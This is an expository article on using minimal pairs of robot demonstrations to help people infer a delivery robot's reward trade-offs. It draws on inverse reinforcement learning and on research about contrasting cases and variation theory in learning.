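# Using contrasting cases and variation theory to design paired robot demonstrations

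## What a viewer must infer from a robot's behaviour

Paired robot demonstrations explain a robot to the people who work or live alongside it. The robot performs a task twice, with only one difference between the runs, and the viewer infers from that difference how the robot balances one goal against another. The method draws on robotics, which has formal models of how an observer infers goals from behaviour, and on educational psychology, which studies what learners gain from comparing examples. It is meant for robots whose goals compete. A robot that has to be quick and also stay clean must sometimes give up speed for cleanliness, and an onlooker cannot see the rate at which it trades one for the other.

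### A delivery robot and its reward function

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a robot that carries a package to a destination across a grid of squares, some of which hold mud. The robot loses 3 points for each patch of mud it crosses and 1 point for each step. The full version also adds 3.5 points for recharging a battery, but on a grid without a charging station, only mud and steps count. The robot follows whichever route scores highest.

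The rule that produces the score is the robot's *reward function*. The things it counts, patches of mud crossed and steps taken, are its *features*, and the number attached to each feature is that feature's *weight*. For this robot the reward function is a weighted sum:

score = (−3 × patches of mud crossed) + (−1 × steps taken)

Robotics researchers often assume this form. Abbeel and Ng used it in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for tasks such as driving, where a designer can list what matters but still find it hard to specify the trade-offs between aims.

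A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through in one run. A *demonstration* is a trajectory together with the situation in which it happened. Lee, Admoni and Simmons used this definition in an earlier paper, *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The situation is part of the definition because a path means little without it. For example, a viewer who sees the robot make a detour can learn something about how it treats mud if mud lies on the straight line, but can learn little if a wall is there instead.

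Suppose the straight route takes six steps and crosses one patch of mud, while the way round takes eight steps and stays dry. Going straight scores −6 − 3 = −9 and going round scores −8, so the robot goes round.

Doubling both weights, to −6 and −2, gives the straight route a score of −18 and the way round −16, so the robot still goes round. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number scales all the scores equally and keeps their order, so a robot that always takes the best-scoring route behaves identically in every situation. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the change to counting money in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same number to every weight, however, can change the behaviour of a robot whose run ends at the destination. Adding 1 to each of the original weights makes them −2 and 0. Steps then carry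 no penalty, and the robot will walk any distance to keep out of the mud.

A viewer can infer the ratio of the weights from the robot's behaviour, but not whether they are −3 and −1 or −6 and −2. This ratio is the *trade-off*, the rate at which the robot gives up one feature for another. Here, one patch of mud is as bad as three steps. A viewer can judge how bad mud is only relative to another feature, which is why, as Lee and colleagues point out, a demonstration has to give information about at least two features at once.

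### Reasoning back from what the robot did

When a robot detours around a brown patch and then returns to its straight path, a viewer has to infer what the robot is taking into account that would explain the detour. People make the same kind of inference about one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, turns and runs back. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand.

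One account of how people infer goals starts from an expectation that agents pursue their goals efficiently, given what they believe about the world. An agent uses its goal and surroundings to choose an action, and a viewer who can see the surroundings and the action reasons backwards to the goal. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon, Schulz and colleagues, 2016) describes much the same habit in terms of costs and rewards: people assume that others act to gain as much reward as they can for the cost. Someone who climbs a steep hill to reach an object, for example, presumably values it more than someone who turns back at the bottom. Similarly, if a robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, a viewer can conclude that avoiding the mud is worth at least that much effort to it.

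Computer scientists call the formal version of this reasoning *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives rewards and learns behaviour that earns a lot of them. The inverse problem, as Ng and Russell set it out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is to extract the reward function from behaviour that is already optimal. Baker and colleagues cast the human side of it as an application of Bayes' rule:

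P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The left-hand side is how strongly the observer should believe in a goal after watching. It increases with how well the goal predicts the observed actions and how plausible the goal was beforehand. The same relation applies to the delivery robot, with "weights" in place of "goal".

Predicting actions from weights requires some idea of what else the robot could have done. A viewer learns about mud from the detour only if they think of the straight route through it and notice that the robot didn't take it. A viewer who instead imagines a ten-step route, and sees the robot take eight, learns that the robot prefers fewer steps but nothing about mud. Lee and colleagues call these imagined alternatives *counterfactuals*, and much of their work concerns which ones a person is likely to consider.

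They also assume that the viewer knows which features count and everything else about the robot's world except the weights. Real viewers may know less. Someone who doesn't know which features count could attribute the detour to a rule about brown surfaces or a habit of turning left, and no estimate of the weights would correct that mistake.

### What one detour leaves open

Even if the viewer knows the list of features, sees the scene clearly and has the right counterfactual in mind, the detour still fits many weightings of those features. The table scores the same two routes for five candidate robots. One route takes six steps and crosses one patch of mud, and the other takes eight dry steps.

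| Mud weight | Step weight | Trade-off (steps per patch) | Score, straight through | Score, going round | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 3 | −9 | −8 | round |
| −6 | −2 | 3 | −18 | −16 | round |
| −2.5 | −1 | 2.5 | −8.5 | −8 | round |
| −10 | −1 | 10 | −16 | −8 | round |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −7 | −8 | through |

The robot's detour around the mud rules out only the bottom row. The robot with weights of −6 and −2 is the original robot with its weights in different units, so confusing the two does no harm. The robots with trade-offs of 2.5 and 10 will eventually behave differently from the original, but a viewer cannot tell them apart from it in this scene. The detour shows that the penalty for a patch of mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps, but it sets no upper limit.

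A large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the observation to Russell in 1998, who saw that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. In the extreme case, the robot's reward weights are all zero, so every route scores the same and anything the robot does is consistent with that reward. Lee and colleagues exclude this case by considering only weights whose squares add up to one, which also fixes the scale of the weights.

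A single detour can mislead even a viewer who uses Bayesian reasoning. Suppose the viewer starts by thinking that trade-offs of 1, 3 and 10 steps per patch of mud are equally likely. If the robot never errs, the detour rules out 1 and leaves 3 and 10 at 50% each. Baker and colleagues model agents that usually, but not always, take the best action, which is closer to how people regard most agents. Under a standard rule of that kind, the odds of choosing one route over another grow exponentially with the difference in their scores. With a step weight of −1, the robot takes the detour about 27% of the time if its trade-off is 1, about 73% if it is 3, and almost always if it is 10. After one detour, the viewer gives these trade-offs probabilities of roughly 13%, 37% and 50%. The viewer now thinks 10 is the most likely trade-off, although it is more than three times the true value. The viewer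 has reasoned correctly from one-sided evidence, since a detour favours higher trade-offs over lower ones.

Viewers use their prior beliefs to settle what the evidence leaves open. After watching the same detour, a viewer who expects robots to be delicate will infer a high penalty for crossing mud, while one who thinks of them as rugged will infer a low one. Both can take the detour as confirmation of what they already believed.

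Well-chosen additional scenes can close the gap. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity about the units of reward, which no evidence can remove and which makes no difference to behaviour, from ambiguity that comes from having watched too few situations. Their example is an agent in a small maze that always takes the shortest path to a square marked x. It may be that only x carries a reward, or that another square, y, carries a smaller one and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour in the original maze. When the walls are moved, the agent's new path shows that y does carry a reward. When they are moved again, so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y, which begins to constrain the relative values of the two squares. Cao and colleagues likewise find that behaviour under the same reward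 in sufficiently different environments can resolve ambiguities that a single environment leaves.

### Why a person needs the trade-off

Knowing a robot's trade-offs is useful largely because it helps people predict what the robot will do. Lee and colleagues mention an engineer who has to certify a delivery robot's navigation, and the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner who wonders how much clutter it will tolerate before it avoids an area. Construction workers sharing a site with a delivery robot, an example from *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, would like to know when it will drive through mud and when it will detour along the path where they are standing. Remembering past routes does not answer such questions, because the next site has a different layout, but the same trade-off still applies there.

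How precisely a viewer needs to know the robot's reward function depends on the layouts the robot will face. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that there is often no need to single out one reward function, since all the plausible candidates may lead to the same outcome in a given application. For example, a viewer might believe that the robot will take up to 2.5 extra steps to avoid each patch of mud, when the true limit is 3. The viewer will still predict the robot correctly wherever it meets a single patch and the way round adds two steps or four. But if there are three patches and the way round adds eight steps, the viewer will expect the robot to go straight through, because they think its limit is 7.5 steps, when it is actually 9 and the robot will go round.

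The other use is correcting the robot. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, consider a robot that is still learning what a person wants. The person knows the right reward function, while the robot has only an estimate, and the person can teach it faster after seeing where the estimate is wrong. For example, a hospital manager might accept ten extra steps to keep mud off the wards. One short detour around a puddle would look fine to that manager. Only someone who knows that the robot will take at most three extra steps can tell that its priorities are wrong, and by how much.

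A designer could instead print the weights, and for two features that may well be enough. Sanneman and Shah expect difficulty as the number of features grows, because a person may be unable to hold many features in mind together, some features may have no meaning that a person can grasp, and someone who understands every number may still fail to turn the numbers into a plan. Planning means scoring the available routes in a new place and finding the best one, which the robot does by computation. Lee and colleagues raise the same concern and add that some features, such as aggressiveness in driving, are hard to define. A demonstration at least shows the viewer a route chosen using those weights.

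### The minimal pair

Linguists have long used *minimal pairs* to discover which sounds speakers of an unfamiliar language treat as distinct. A minimal pair is two words that differ in meaning but in only one sound, such as "bat" and "pat", which show that the contrast between b and p matters in English. The method works because the other sounds stay the same. "Bat" and "pin" also differ in meaning, but they differ in every sound, so comparing them does not show which difference is responsible.

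A minimal pair is two robot demonstrations that differ in one chosen respect and match in the others. For example, the scene from the table can be paired with one in which a wall next to the mud is one square longer, so that going round adds four steps instead of two. The start, the destination and the mud stay where they were. In the original scene, the robot goes round because that scores −8, against −9 for driving through. In the altered scene, going round would score −10, so the robot drives straight through. Because only the wall has changed, the viewer has good reason to attribute the new route to it. The viewer can also infer that the robot's penalty for crossing the mud is greater than that for two extra steps and less than that for four.

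A linguist needs "bat" and "pat" only to establish that a difference matters. A robot's viewer has to learn how much mud matters relative to steps, so the designer must also choose the size of the change carefully.

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses an early form of this idea. Its method for choosing demonstrations favours successive scenes that look alike, so viewers can easily notice when a new obstacle changes the robot's route. The full proposal makes the matching deliberate. For each trade-off that people need to understand, the robot shows a pair of demonstrations that differ only in that trade-off.

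An algorithm would gain little from demonstrations that differ in only one respect. The learner that Amin and Singh describe can combine evidence from any collection of mazes, however different, because it tests each candidate reward function against all of them. People have limited attention and do not know in advance which detail of a scene to watch. The argument for holding everything else constant therefore depends on how people learn from comparisons, and on whether changing one thing at a time is the best way to teach them.

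## Evidence that comparing cases helps people find a principle

The argument for minimal pairs combines three claims about learning:

- People learn more from comparing cases than from studying the same cases one at a time.
- Working through contrasting cases prepares people to understand an explanation that follows.
- The cases should differ in one respect only.

Pairing robot demonstrations is useful only if comparing them teaches people more than two unrelated demonstrations would. Even if it does, the contrast may mainly prepare people for an explanation, and then someone still has to explain the robot to them. If cases with several differences teach just as well, the designer doesn't need to match the two scenes in every other detail. Each of these points needs its own evidence. Educational psychologists have tested comparison and preparation with stories, business cases and school science,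 mostly with favourable results. Those experiments provide almost no evidence about how many differences the cases should have.

*Contrasting cases* are examples that a teacher groups so that their differences draw attention to a property learners would otherwise miss. *A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998) illustrates the idea with scissors. Most people can read that a dressmaker cut cloth with scissors and feel they have understood, without knowing what a dressmaker's scissors are like. Comparing them with other kinds makes their particular features easier to notice. For instance, one finger hole is larger than the other, so that two or three fingers fit and the hand stays steady.

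Schwartz and Bransford also describe an early experiment by Dibble in which adults learned names for the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet. Beforehand, one group spent 12 minutes copying the letters, another spent 10 minutes contrasting each letter with every other, and a third had no preparation. The copying group took as long to learn the names as the group with no preparation, while the contrasting group learned them significantly faster.

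### One story or two

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, studied whether people can apply a solution from one setting to another, using a medical puzzle called the radiation problem. A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in their way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

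Before attempting the puzzle, participants read a story with the same kind of solution. In one story, a general cannot send his whole army to a fortress down a single road, so he splits it into small groups that converge on the fortress from several roads. Only about a fifth of participants used the analogy without prompting. Gick and Holyoak tried having people summarize the story, telling them its principle, and adding a diagram, but none of these helped much when people had only one story.

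Some participants read the story about the general and a second one about firefighters who put out a blaze from several sides at once. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people given two stories solved the puzzle significantly more often than people given one, both before the experimenter hinted that the stories were relevant and in the final total, which included people who needed the hint.

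The hint lets researchers distinguish noticing an analogy from applying it. People who solve the puzzle before the hint have noticed the connection unaided, while those who solve it only after the hint can apply the idea but didn't see that it was relevant. People who watch a robot demonstration have to do both without a hint. When a construction worker meets the delivery robot on a new site, nobody reminds them that last week's demonstration applies there.

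The result is imperfect evidence that comparison helps. People who read two stories saw the idea of convergence twice, so repetition could explain part of the gain. Participants may also have guessed that the experimenter had given them the stories for a reason. Spencer and Weisberg (1986) found that people showed no transfer to the radiation problem when a delay or a change of context separated it from the story.

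### Negotiation cases, compared or studied separately

Experiments on negotiation training control for repetition by giving two groups the same two cases. The cases illustrate a strategy that leaves both sides better off than a simple compromise would, such as each side giving way on the issue it cares less about. One group compares the cases while the other analyses them separately, and then both groups negotiate something new.

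*Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 1999) found that business school students who drew an analogy between cases were nearly three times more likely to use the negotiation strategy they illustrated than students who received the cases separately. *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (2003), by the same researchers, tested teams in face-to-face bargaining. Teams that compared the cases again transferred the strategy more often, while teams that analysed the cases separately did no better than teams with no training. This is strong support for comparison, since both groups of trained teams had the same material.

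In a further set of negotiation experiments, published in 2003, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson found that novices who compared two cases grasped the general strategy better, and transferred it better, than novices who studied the cases separately. Asking learners to describe what the cases had in common helped most. Booth, Sharma and colleagues cite these experiments in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, a review that applies theories of learning to robots.

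Rattley, in *Promoting the transfer of domain principle knowledge through brief example training*, found that several kinds of short training with examples besides comparison also promoted transfer of a negotiation strategy. Support for such training was limited when the aim was to make people aware of ethical issues. The benefit seemed to depend on both the subject and the difficulty of the material. A robot designer therefore has good reason to prefer comparison to separate viewing, but less reason to assume that it beats every other form of teaching.

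### How comparison works

The usual explanation for these results is *structure-mapping theory*, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983. According to the theory, people understand a case partly through the relations between the things in it, and they compare two cases by matching things that play the same role in those relations.

In the stories about the general and the doctor, the fortress corresponds to the tumour because each is the target. The army corresponds to the rays, and the roads correspond to the directions the rays come from. An army looks nothing like a ray, so a person who matched things by appearance would miss the connection. According to the theory, people prefer matches that preserve a system of connected relations, such as a chain of causes or a mathematical dependence, over matches based on isolated resemblances.

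Once people match the parts of two cases, they can more easily see the relations the cases share. In the army and ray cases, a force that is too strong to send along one path can arrive in parts along several. A person can remember this as a *schema*, a general outline that leaves out the soldiers and rays, and may retain it more easily if it has a name. Matching the parts also lets people use one case to fill gaps in the other. Someone who has matched the army with the rays, and knows that the general divided his army, can infer that the doctor should divide the rays.

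Alignment also makes some differences easier to notice. An *alignable difference* is a difference between corresponding parts of two cases that otherwise share a structure. For example, the delivery robot goes round a patch of mud when the detour adds two steps, but drives through when it adds four. A viewer can match the mud and the detour in one scene with those in the other. In both scenes the robot weighs extra steps against mud, but the length of the detour and the route the robot takes differ. These differences are alignable, and because both belong to the same relation, the viewer has a reason to connect them.

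If the second scene had a charging station and the first had nothing like it, the difference would not be alignable. The viewer could see that the station was new but would have nothing to compare it with.

Booth and colleagues describe this problem in software that helps people compare robots. Most of the methods they reviewed choose informative moments for each robot separately and show them side by side. The moments come from different situations, so they may be hard or even impossible to compare. Amitai and Amir's method instead runs two robots' decision rules in parallel and finds situations where the rules lead to different actions. Viewers see both robots start from the same situation, so the difference in what they do is alignable.

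Structure-mapping theory gives designers a reason to make two scenes alike, because viewers can then match their parts easily. The theory doesn't require the scenes to differ in only one way. If the second scene had a longer way round and a heavier package, a viewer could still match route with route and package with package. But as with "bat" and "pin", easy alignment would not tell them which difference was responsible.

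### Contrast before an explanation

Schwartz and Bransford wanted to know how comparing cases helps people understand a later explanation. They suspected that lectures often fail because students cannot yet make the distinctions the lecturer takes for granted. Someone who has already found a puzzling difference in some data is better prepared to learn why it occurs.

Their students learned eight findings about memory. One set of materials contained simplified data from individual participants in studies of what people remember about a visit to the doctor. The students had to find and graph the important patterns. For example, everyone in one study remembered that the patient had forgotten his wallet, although they forgot most of the other unusual events in the story. Many students graphed this pattern, but few could explain it. The lecture explained that people remember events that get in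 the way of a goal.

About a week after the instruction, students had to predict what readers would remember from a new passage about washing clothes. A student who had understood the point about the wallet could predict that readers would remember a line about red items, since red dye in a white wash would defeat the purpose of washing.

In the first experiment, 21 undergraduates analysed the data for one group of findings, read a summary of the patterns for the other, and then heard a lecture on both. They scored 93% on a true-or-false test covering all the findings. But their predictions mostly used the findings whose data they had analysed, a difference the true-or-false test did not detect.

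The second experiment compared analysis with a more demanding kind of reading. Eighteen graduate students analysed one set of cases and read a chapter about it, then read another chapter and wrote a two- to three-page summary. They picked out about as many of the target ideas in their analyses as in their summaries, and reported spending about the same time on each. Analysis still led to more predictions. Even when students had missed a pattern in the data, they had a 44% chance of later using the related idea from the chapter, compared with 26% when they had written the idea in a summary. Schwartz and Bransford take this as a sign that finding some of the distinctions had helped students understand others when they read about them.

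The third experiment tested whether people needed the explanation. After 80 minutes of preparation, 36 students either attended a 30-minute lecture or spent the same time looking for more patterns.

| Preparation | What followed | Predictions made, as a share of those possible |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed contrasting data | Lecture | 43.8% |
| Analysed contrasting data | Further analysis | 16.7% |
| Summarized a chapter | Lecture | 14.6% |

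Students who analysed the data and then heard the lecture used an average of 1.75 of the four findings, while the other two groups averaged fewer than one, so neither the analysis nor the lecture was enough alone.

This result is a concern for anyone who plans to show paired demonstrations without explanation. Viewers may notice that the robot changed its route but not know what general rule to infer. Some will work it out, because a trade-off between mud and steps is much simpler than a theory of memory, but a short explanation after the pair would help those who don't.

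The experiments were small, and their conditions differed in several ways at once. The psychologist John Sweller objected that a student who analyzes data before a lecture gets different materials, in a different order, from one who summarizes a chapter first. The advantage might come from the cases, from the timing of the explanation or from both. Schwartz and Bransford acknowledge that comparing whole methods of instruction cannot easily isolate the cause.

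### Inventing a measure before learning the formula

Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011), in *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, answered Sweller by giving both groups the same cases. The participants were 13- and 14-year-olds studying density at one American middle school. A worksheet showed two buses from each of three companies that transport clowns. The buses had different numbers of clowns and compartments, but each company packed both of its buses equally tightly. For example, one company's buses both had one clown per compartment.

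Half the students learned the formula for density, saw a worked example and then practised on the worksheet. The others had to invent a "crowdedness index" that would work for every company, and heard the standard explanation only after several such tasks. Both groups later tried a problem about the stiffness of trampolines, which doesn't involve density but also requires a ratio, in this case between the number of people standing on the fabric and how far it stretches. Schwartz and colleagues ran the experiment with 128 students, then repeated it with some changes with another 120 at the same school. The table gives average scores as percentages.

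| Measure | Invented first, experiment 1 | Told first, experiment 1 | Invented first, experiment 2 | Told first, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratios recalled when redrawing the worksheet | 75.5 | 52.3 | 58.6 | 38.4 |
| Surface details recalled when redrawing it | 27.1 | 31.3 | 33.1 | 28.5 |
| Ratios used for the trampolines | 53.5 | 23.0 | 50.9 | 23.3 |
| Word problems on density and speed | 70.1 | 75.2 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

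The two groups did about equally well on the word problems, so the students who were told first had learned to use the formulas. But they were less likely to remember the ratios that the worksheet illustrated, and less than half as likely to use a ratio in the trampoline problem. In the first experiment, this gap remained three weeks after instruction, even though the told-first students had attended a lecture on the importance of ratios in physics. In the second experiment, lower-achieving students who invented an index used ratios on the trampoline problem more often than higher-achieving students who learned the formula first (40.9% versus 32.9%).

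This experiment is especially relevant to paired demonstrations because the robot's trade-off is also a ratio. In the first experiment, students who did not use ratios usually judged the trampolines by a single quantity, such as the number of people or the amount of stretch. They ranked the fabrics correctly only 1% of the time, compared with 96% for students who used ratios in most of their answers. Someone watching the robot can make the same mistake by remembering only that it avoids mud, or only that it favors short routes. The viewer's task is harder than the students' because a single choice by the robot gives only an upper or lower limit on its trade-off, whereas a student can calculate the crowding in any one bus.

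Both groups worked with the same contrasting cases, so the cases alone cannot explain why one group did better. The groups differed in whether students looked for a rule themselves before learning it. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that having to find one index for every company makes students look across the cases, while students who already have a formula can apply it to each bus in turn. They cite Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson's warning that learners often fail to make a useful comparison even when two cases are side by side.

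A robot designer could apply this by asking viewers to state one rule that explains both demonstrations, then explaining the trade-off. The equal scores on the word problems suggest that explaining the trade-off first may work just as well for people who only need to do routine calculations with it.

### Looking for similarities or differences

Researchers have found that comparison helps people learn in many settings. Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2017), in *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction*, give the examples of babies learning to tell dogs from cats, preschoolers learning words and business students learning to negotiate contracts. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe comparing examples during learning as the best-established way to help people apply a relation they have learned to a new case.

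*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of many experiments on comparing cases to estimate an average effect. Learners who compared cases scored an average of 0.50 standard deviations higher than learners taught in other ways (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). If scores follow a normal distribution, a learner at the middle of the group that compared cases would do better than about 69% of the learners taught in other ways.

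The gain estimated by Alfieri and colleagues is worthwhile, though much smaller than the average effect of 1.61 that Marzano, Pickering and Pollock had reported earlier. *Using Similarities and Differences*, a later meta-analysis of school studies, explains that the earlier figure was for a teaching strategy that also included classification, analogies and metaphors. The estimate by Alfieri and colleagues is more relevant to a robot designer, but it averages over so many kinds of lesson that it is a poor guide to the effect of any particular pair of demonstrations.

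Alfieri and colleagues also tested 15 factors that might explain why comparison worked better in some experiments than in others. Four made a reliable difference. People learned more when their task was to find similarities, when they received the principle after the comparison, when the material was perceptual and when they took the test immediately.

The finding about similarities fits poorly with a method that relies on differences, but it is a correlation across experiments that may also have differed in other ways. Researchers will naturally ask for similarities when they want people to extract a principle from two unlike stories, and for differences when they want people to tell two categories apart. Whether an experiment asked for similarities or differences may therefore partly reflect what the researchers were trying to teach.

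In structure-mapping theory, noticing similarities and differences are parts of the same process. People have to match the parts of two cases before they can notice an alignable difference, so asking about similarities first could help them find it. With a minimal pair, though, almost everything in the two scenes is the same, so the question might get a trivial answer, such as that both contain a wall and some mud.

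Asking about similarities makes more sense across two pairs. In the original pair, the robot accepts two extra steps to avoid one patch of mud but refuses four. In another pair, on a larger site, the direct route crosses two patches, and the robot accepts four extra steps to avoid them but refuses eight. The layouts may look different, but in both pairs the robot will take two extra steps per patch and will not take four. The difference within each pair sets limits on the trade-off, and the similarity between the pairs shows that the trade-off comes from the robot rather than from one layout.

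The other factors matter for robots too. The benefit of giving the principle afterwards agrees with Schwartz and Bransford's finding, and the result for perceptual material is encouraging for demonstrations that people watch. Because the effects were larger on immediate tests, a designer who questions viewers as soon as a demonstration ends may overestimate how much they will remember when they next meet the robot.

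### The number of differences

None of the experiments on stories, negotiation, memory or density tested whether it matters if the cases differ in one respect or in several. The stories about the general and the firefighters have almost nothing in common except the principle. The negotiation experiments varied how people studied the cases, not how similar the cases were. In the density experiments, every student had the same worksheet.

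That worksheet contains something close to a minimal pair. Two of its buses have the same number of clowns but different numbers of compartments, so a student who compares them can see that the number of clowns alone does not determine how crowded a bus is. Other pairs on the page differ in both numbers but have the same ratio of clowns to compartments. We can't tell from the students' results which comparisons helped, or whether students needed both kinds. Schwartz and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Gick and Paterson in which adding *near misses*, contrasts that differ on a single dimension, improved transfer.

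Schwartz and Bransford say they did not formally test what makes a good set of contrasting cases. Their cases combined several contrasts with the ordinary variation in people's memories. They believe their students coped because they already knew something about how people think, and that less experienced learners may need simpler cases to avoid getting lost in minor differences. The researchers also gave students who had not yet studied algebra a choice of contrasting graphs, which had less clutter than the memory data. These students discussed what the axes and scales meant, while students who had only one correct graph tended to read off individual points.

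They also see a benefit in complexity, because people eventually have to recognize what matters amid a lot of irrelevant detail. They suggest that the most important quality of a set of contrasting cases may be that its contrasts match what the learner is supposed to learn. For a robot, this means the difference between two demonstrations should reveal the trade-off, but it leaves open whether anything else may change too. The more specific advice to vary one aspect while holding the others constant comes from variation theory, and Booth and colleagues recommend it for robots.

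## Varying one aspect while holding the others fixed

Booth and colleagues take this advice from *variation theory*, an account of learning that the Swedish education researcher Ference Marton developed with colleagues. Åkerlind's *Phenomenography and variation theory* (2025) traces it to Marton and Shirley Booth's 1997 book *Learning and Awareness* (this is not the Booth of the robot review). Marton and Booth argued that people become aware of an aspect of something only by experiencing variation in that aspect. Marton's later book on the theory has an even stronger title, *Necessary Conditions of Learning* (2014).

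Marton and Pang (2013), in *Meanings are acquired from experiencing differences against a background of sameness*, illustrate the idea with a world in which everything is green. People there could not notice green, because they would never have seen another colour. Parents and teachers often ignore this point when they show a child one dog after another, say "dog" each time, and hope the child will work out what the animals have in common. A child who has never met any other animal cannot tell whether the word means dogs or animals in general. Marton and Pang call this teaching method *induction* and argue that it can give learners a new name for an idea they already have, but cannot teach them the idea itself. To learn the idea, they need to experience a difference, such as a dog beside a cat, while other things stay the same.

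### What the learner has to notice

Variation theory starts from what a teacher wants people to learn. Marton and Pang (2006), in *On Some Necessary Conditions of Learning*, call this the *object of learning* and define it as a specific insight, skill or capability. It includes both content and what the learner should be able to do with it. For example, reciting the definition of a triangle's altitude and recognizing an altitude in an unfamiliar drawing involve the same content but are different objects of learning.

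A *critical aspect* is something the learner must notice to master the object of learning. Which aspects are critical depends on the learner as well as the subject. Guo and Pang (2011), in *Learning a mathematical concept from comparing examples*, give the example of a child who believes that all fruit is round. A botanist would call shape a surface feature because it doesn't determine whether something is a fruit. But shape is still critical for this child, so the teacher should show the child a fruit that isn't round, such as a banana.

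The altitude of a triangle is a line segment from one corner that meets the opposite side, or an extension of that side, at a right angle. Guo and Pang cite a study by Fischbein and Nachlieli in which 61% of students in grades 9 to 11 could not draw the required altitude in a right-angled or obtuse triangle. Guo and Pang identified six critical aspects for fourth-grade pupils. Three come from the definition: the segment passes through a corner, it is perpendicular to a side, and the corner is opposite that side. The other three come from pupils' common mistakes: an altitude can point in any direction, it can lie outside the triangle or along one of its sides, and each side has its own altitude.

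### Contrast, generalization and fusion in a triangle

A teacher draws a triangle with corners A, B and C and adds the altitude from A to the side BC. Next to it, the teacher draws the same triangle with a segment that also meets BC at a right angle but starts partway along the side AB, so it is not an altitude. Because the other critical aspects match, a pupil can see that an altitude has to pass through a corner. This is *contrast*, in which only the aspect in focus varies. The second segment is also necessarily shorter because it starts lower down, so the two drawings match in the other critical aspects but not in every property.

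Two more pairs cover the rest of the definition. In the first pair, both segments start at A but only one meets BC at a right angle. In the second, both segments start at a corner and are perpendicular to a side, but in one drawing the corner is at the end of that side instead of opposite it.

In their 2006 paper, Marton and Pang distinguish contrast, which means experiencing a quality together with its alternative, from *separation*, which means experiencing one dimension vary while the others stay fixed. A pair that differs in a single aspect provides both. By 2013 they were using "contrast" more broadly, to cover both.

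In *generalization*, the aspect in focus stays fixed while others vary. The teacher turns the triangle and its altitude to several positions, and the segment remains an altitude even when it is not vertical. The teacher can also draw an obtuse triangle in which the altitude falls outside. Pupils who thought an altitude had to be vertical and inside the triangle now have reason to drop both conditions.

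The rotated triangles are a generalization if the focus is on what makes a segment an altitude. For a pupil who has never thought about direction, they are also a contrast in direction, which is how Guo and Pang describe them.

*Fusion* varies all the critical aspects together. On one page, the teacher shows all three altitudes of an acute triangle, a right-angled triangle and an obtuse triangle. The nine segments start at different corners, point in different directions and lie in different places, so a pupil has to consider all the aspects at once to see why each is an altitude. Guo and Pang recommend contrast first, then fusion, then generalization to other settings.

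### The argument from controlled comparison

Variation theory is about what people notice, but there is also a logical argument for changing one thing at a time. If two situations differ in only one respect and have different outcomes, an observer can attribute the difference in outcome to that respect. If two things change, the observer cannot attribute it to either one.

Suppose a child rolls a ball down a ramp, then makes the ramp steeper and smoother, and the ball rolls 50 centimetres further. The steeper slope may have added all 50 centimetres, none of them, or 30, with the smoother surface adding the other 20. If the child changes only the steepness and the ball rolls 30 centimetres further, the steeper slope accounts for the 30.

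Children do not always vary one thing at a time unprompted. In 1999, Chen and Klahr studied how children aged seven to ten learn to design controlled comparisons, using ramps and other apparatus. Children learned the strategy when an adult explained it and asked them questions about their tests, but questions alone did not improve their designs. Someone who does not see the point of a controlled comparison may learn less from one that another person has prepared.

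The logical argument for changing one thing at a time has limits, because observers can also separate two effects by correctly combining enough comparisons that change both. Suppose a steep, smooth ramp beats a shallow, rough one by 50 centimetres, and a steep, rough ramp beats a shallow, smooth one by 10. If the effects of steepness and smoothness simply add up, their sum is 50 and their difference is 10, so steepness adds 30 centimetres and smoothness adds 20. The controlled test would give the same answer. Most people would find it easier, but that is a psychological advantage rather than a logical one.

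A controlled comparison can also mislead someone who applies its result too widely. Steepness may matter less on a rough surface than on a smooth one, but a test on the smooth ramp shows only the effect of steepness on that ramp. To learn how the effect changes on carpet, the child has to vary the surface as well, which is the purpose of generalization and fusion.

### Lessons about prices

Marton and Pang (2006) compared five economics classes in Hong Kong. The teachers wanted students to understand what happens to a price when supply and demand change together. If both fall, the price may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which falls further. One test question was why the price of live chickens fell after the government killed about 1.2 million chickens during a bird flu outbreak. A full answer compares the drop in supply with the drop in demand. Before the lessons, only one of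 the 169 students made such a comparison.

Two teachers who already knew variation theory planned three lessons together, and three teachers who did not know it planned their own. Both groups changed demand alone, then supply alone, and then both. The first group used one product throughout, face masks during the SARS outbreak, while the second switched between a slimming service and a bus service. The first group also varied the size of each change, included cases where supply and demand moved in opposite directions, and put several outcomes in one diagram.

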